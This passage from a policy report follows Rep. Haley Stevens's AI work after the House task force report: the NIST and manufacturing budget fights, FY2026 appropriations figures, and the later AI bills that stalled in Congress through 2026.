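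The Senate received the bill on 24 February and sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Modern Action, a website for contacting representatives about bills, still listed that referral as the latest action in August 2026. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that a measure on electricity costs was the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections. Unless the Senate passes H.R. 3679 before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse like its predecessor. Someone else would then have to introduce it a third time, because Stevens will have left the House.

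## Her response to the report and what became of its proposals

Stevens does not appear to have issued a statement when the task force published its report on 17 December 2024. Valerie Foushee, Don Beyer and Yvette Clarke did, and all three singled out civil rights.

Foushee claimed the most credit, saying she was proud to have championed "several key priorities outlined in this report". Her office's *Rep. Foushee and Members of the Bipartisan House Task Force* (2024) lists among these the chapter on civil rights, wider access to AI research and education, a permanent National AI Research Resource, and attention to AI's energy use. Graham's *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations* reports that Beyer welcomed the warnings about bias and the emphasis on transparency. He added that the CREATE AI Act, which he co-led, would carry out the recommendation on the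 research resource.

Clarke, a New York Democrat who had introduced bills on deepfakes and algorithmic bias, was more reserved. She was pleased with the findings but said they were "not a complete summation of my priorities and goals" (Office of Yvette Clarke, 2024). Her statement is the clearest evidence that a member could sign the report and still want more than it offered. Stevens left no comparable statement of her own view.

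### An article six days later

Stevens published an article on AI, *Balancing Business Innovation While Protecting National Security* (Stevens 2024), on 23 December. A note at the end lists her as a member of the task force, but she never mentions its report. She may have written the article before the report came out, since she says her small-business bill "recently passed" the Science Committee, which had approved it in September.

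Stevens describes AI as having three ingredients (algorithms, computing power and data) and considers data the most important. She argues that good data reduces bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. She wants the data to represent all Americans, and says she cosponsored legislation for the National AI Research Resource partly for that reason. Her emphasis on data is unusual, since Obernolte had defended the resource mainly as a source of computing power.

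Stevens argues that if companies and researchers are going to hold large amounts of personal data, people need some assurance that it is safe. She therefore supports privacy research and wants the AI Safety Institute to work on confidentiality. She also wants data to move across borders for trade and innovation, but without harming national security. She names China as the main competitor but does not explain which data should stay in the United States.

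The most concrete part of her response concerns Michigan. Her county has the country's largest concentration of Tier 1 car suppliers, the firms that sell directly to carmakers. Manufacturers there told her they already used AI to build digital twins, which are computer models of a product that engineers can test before making the real thing. They also said they needed investment. The small-business bill she offers in reply would give them advice but no money.

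Much of this overlaps with the report. The task force wanted Congress to write the research resource into law, support work on evaluation and standards, and help small firms that lacked the knowledge or technical resources to adopt AI. The report also has chapters on data privacy and national security. But Stevens had taken most of these positions before December, so the overlap does not show that she endorsed the report or wrote any of it.

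Her three colleagues treated bias as a civil rights issue, while Stevens's article treats it as a problem of data quality. Better data helps when a system performs badly for people missing from its training data. It helps much less when the data accurately records past discrimination, as old lending decisions may, because a system can learn to repeat the pattern. In 2022 Stevens had discussed discrimination in lending, so the article's narrower treatment may simply reflect its short length and business audience.

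### Science cuts and competition with China

Stevens commented on the task force at a hearing on 8 April 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had reached the top of several app stores that January. Stevens (2025) said the task force "took a hard look at the state of AI, including in testing and evaluation". She listed bills that the Science Committee had approved in the previous Congress, including her own small-business bill and the one to authorise the AI Safety Institute, and said she hoped Obernolte, the subcommittee's new chairman, would take them up again quickly. She did not say which of the task force's recommendations she favoured.

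She spent more of the statement on the Trump administration, whose policies she thought would help China catch up. She said China was only months behind the United States, and that it had trained more specialists, shared its models openly, and "distilled" American models by training new models on their outputs. She argued that the American lead was too small for the country to risk weakening the agencies that support its research. A rumoured cut of two-thirds at NSF, she said, "tells me we're not going to compete with China". She also objected to dismissals of experts at NSF, NIST and three other science agencies, to expected budget cuts, and to the withholding of money that Congress had already approved.

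The claim is more convincing over ten years than over one. Private companies pay to train the leading American models, so a smaller NSF budget would not have let DeepSeek overtake them that summer. The damage would come later, through fewer doctoral students and less of the basic research that companies build on. Even if the cuts fell on other subjects, it would be hard to keep them from harming AI, which draws heavily on mathematics, statistics and computer engineering. But the size of the cut was still only a rumour, and Congress had the final decision on funding.

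Stevens also argued that the administration was promoting large data centres while its new tariffs raised the price of building them. A week earlier, it had announced that it was winding down the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers cope with supply disruptions such as, in her words, "a global trade war".

### The dispute over NIST's budget

In January 2026, Stevens criticised the president's proposed budget for the 2026 fiscal year at a hearing on the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy published the previous July. In her prepared statement, she said the budget would cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminate over 500 jobs in its laboratory programme. She expected this to hold back NIST's AI work, weaken its privacy and cybersecurity standards, and limit its help for advanced manufacturing. She also said the administration had tried repeatedly in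 2025 to eliminate the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

She defended the partnership by saying that its Michigan centre had created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024, and that every dollar spent on the programme produced $18 of output. Such figures usually depend on what client firms report, and it is hard to know how many of the jobs would have existed anyway, though the programme could return far less than $18 per dollar spent and still be worth keeping.

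The administration had justified the cut by saying that NIST had funded awards for curricula that advanced "a radical climate agenda", MeriTalk reported. Even if that were a good reason to cancel the awards, it would not be a reason for the government to stop advising small manufacturers.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was the witness at the hearing. Lima-Strong (2026) records their exchange in *Transcript*. Stevens asked him to commit to making the partnership central to a national manufacturing strategy. She asked the same for Manufacturing USA, a network of research institutes that bring companies and universities together. Kratsios's office was updating the strategy with NIST, but he made no commitment. He replied, correctly, that the Commerce Department ran the programme, and said he would like to continue the conversation with the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

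Kratsios answered other criticisms more directly. He said the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI research steady even while trying to "right size the budget". This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the White House was abandoning AI research, but it does not address the manufacturing programme or the staff NIST had lost. When Suhas Subramanyam asked why NIST had fired more than 400 people, Kratsios said he was not familiar with those dismissals, but he defended the practice of reviewing whether an agency had the right staff for its legal duties and the president's goals.

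Stevens and Kratsios argued over money, but their views of NIST's purpose were closer. Kratsios thought the testing of a handful of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, got too much attention. He wanted NIST to develop ways to measure the specialised models that banks, hospitals and farms would use. Stevens had asked for much the same in 2023.

Stevens and Kratsios probably disagree about what NIST should measure. The Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. Kratsios described this as keeping political rhetoric out of a scientific agency. In 2022, Stevens began her case for NIST's AI work by citing biased credit and housing decisions. An agency can't test for such bias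 without deciding which differences between groups matter.

Congress settled the budget nine days after the hearing. The spending act became law on 23 January 2026, according to LegiList's *Computers and Information Technology*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the agency's figures, shown below in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | White House request for 2026 | Law for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
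| Laboratory research | 857 | 707 | 844 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 88 | 88 | 128 |
| Earmarked outside projects | 0 | 0 | 663 |
| Total | 1,157 | 832 | 1,847 |

The proposed $325 million cut would have taken $150 million from laboratory research and all $175 million from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Congress left the partnership's funding unchanged and cut research by $13 million, or about 1.5%. Nearly all of the large rise in NIST's total funding came from earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects. Without earmarks, NIST gained about $27 million, which went to its buildings.

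Congress also required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST may not reduce the number of active manufacturing centres, and at least 85% of the partnership's money must go directly to them. These conditions make it harder for the administration to accept the money and still wind the programme down.

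The result on funding was close to what Stevens had argued for, but there is no good reason to credit her with it. She did not sit on the Appropriations Committee, and the House spending subcommittee had already proposed raising NIST's budget by nearly $123 million. The new law also did not bring back the people who had left.

### From recommendations to bills

An annual spending law can protect existing programmes, but many of the task force's recommendations needed new legislation. In an interview reported in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, Beyer said the work had given Congress "a great running start". But the recommendations had made little progress by early June 2025, which he blamed on the time the House had spent on keeping the government funded and on President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Members of both parties were encouraging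 Speaker Johnson to set up a second task force, but they did not know whether he would.

Beyer also said that all 24 members had endorsed 14 bills. This is hard to reconcile with Clarke's remark that the members had not set out to detail specific legislative recommendations, or with DLA Piper's observation that the report endorsed no specific bill. The members may have agreed on the 14 bills separately. Without the list, it is unclear whether Stevens's small-business bill was one of them.

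The White House moved faster than Congress in some areas. At the January 2026 hearing, Obernolte said that many of the recommendations matched the AI Action Plan, including those on computing power for researchers, AI education in schools, and evaluation. These ideas all had wide support, so the administration may not have taken them from the task force. Obernolte still wanted laws, because the Biden and Trump administrations had each set up their own body to test AI and he thought it unhealthy for every new administration to start again. When he asked whether Congress should write the current centre into law, Kratsios praised its work on standards but did not answer directly.

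In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 existing proposals. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes it as an attempt to act on many of the task force's recommendations. The bill covers testing, research, the government's use of AI, education, fraud, deepfakes and whistleblower protection.

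The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) also has a subtitle, "Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement", with a section on resources to help small businesses use AI. LegiPlex's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists as a related bill H.R. 3679, which Stevens co-leads and which is on the same subject. The package therefore gave the idea behind that bill a second way to become law. It has no equivalent section for her privacy research bill, and Stevens is not among the five sponsors that LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) names.

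House leaders referred the package to seven committees, and LegiScan lists no action after the day it was introduced. This is partly because the package is so broad. A task force with members from twenty committees could agree on general recommendations, but a bill on the same subjects has to go through several committees that each control part of it.

### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

Obernolte released a different package on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was not on the task force. Their Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo independent audits twice a year. It would also require all developers of these models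 to report critical safety incidents to the government.

In return, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override and the new duties on audits and transparency would both last three years. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI after its release.

The draft went well beyond the task force's report. In 2024 the members had recommended only a study of whether to override state laws, and they had favoured regulating AI sector by sector, but the new duties would apply to a general-purpose model however it was used. The draft also addressed job losses more directly. ENR's *House AI Bill Targets Workforce, Data-Center Infrastructure as Contractors Expand Use* reports that employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in certain mass layoffs and estimate what share of the lost jobs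 it accounted for.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The limit on state laws was among the most disputed provisions, and the consumer group Public Citizen said it would "strip states of their authority" before adequate federal safeguards existed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft, as did some Democrats, including Subramanyam. DLA Piper does not name Stevens among the draft's supporters, but that does not mean she opposed it.

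The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists no section on small businesses in its contents. Stevens did not sponsor any of the bills that DLA Piper lists as part of it. On funding for testing, though, the draft is much closer to her views than the April package was. It would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whereas the April package included $10 million for a single year.

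### Ten bills and the end of the Congress

Smaller bills made more progress. On 25 June the Science Committee approved ten of them, including bills on the testing centre, the research resource and the AI workforce. Several of the others also correspond to recommendations in the report. For example, the members had recommended better tracking of data centres' power use, and one bill would have NIST improve how the government measures their energy and water use. Others would support AI teaching in schools, voluntary documentation for AI models, and research on how to identify AI-generated content.

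Eight of the ten bills passed without opposition, and the other two passed by 34 votes to 1, according to the House Science Committee. It probably helped that the bills were small in scale and that one committee could deal with them all. Stevens is not named on the committee's list of amendments.

Despite the near-unanimous votes, the parties had some real disagreements. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centres affect the communities around them, but she did not offer her amendment. She told the committee that Republicans had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did, Roll Call reported. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Zoe Lofgren complained that Republicans had defeated several Democratic priorities or kept them out of the debate.

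One of those priorities resembled something Stevens had argued in 2024, that local colleges could train many more people to use AI. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an amendment to allow up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. The committee voted it down, although Vince Fong, the bill's Republican sponsor, had described such centres as part of his bill in January.

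In July Obernolte introduced part of the June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also describes the bill as drawn from the wider draft.

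Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had passed committee by 17 September, none of which had reached the House floor. As of early December 2026, this Congress ends in less than a month, and a bill that passed the House now would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

Stevens lost the Democratic primary for the US Senate to Abdul El-Sayed in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed projected to win Michigan Democratic Senate primary, defeating Haley Stevens* (2026). She is serving out her House term. FOX 2 Detroit's *Haley Stevens on what's next* gives her last day in office as 2 January 2027, but under the Constitution the term ends at noon on 3 January.
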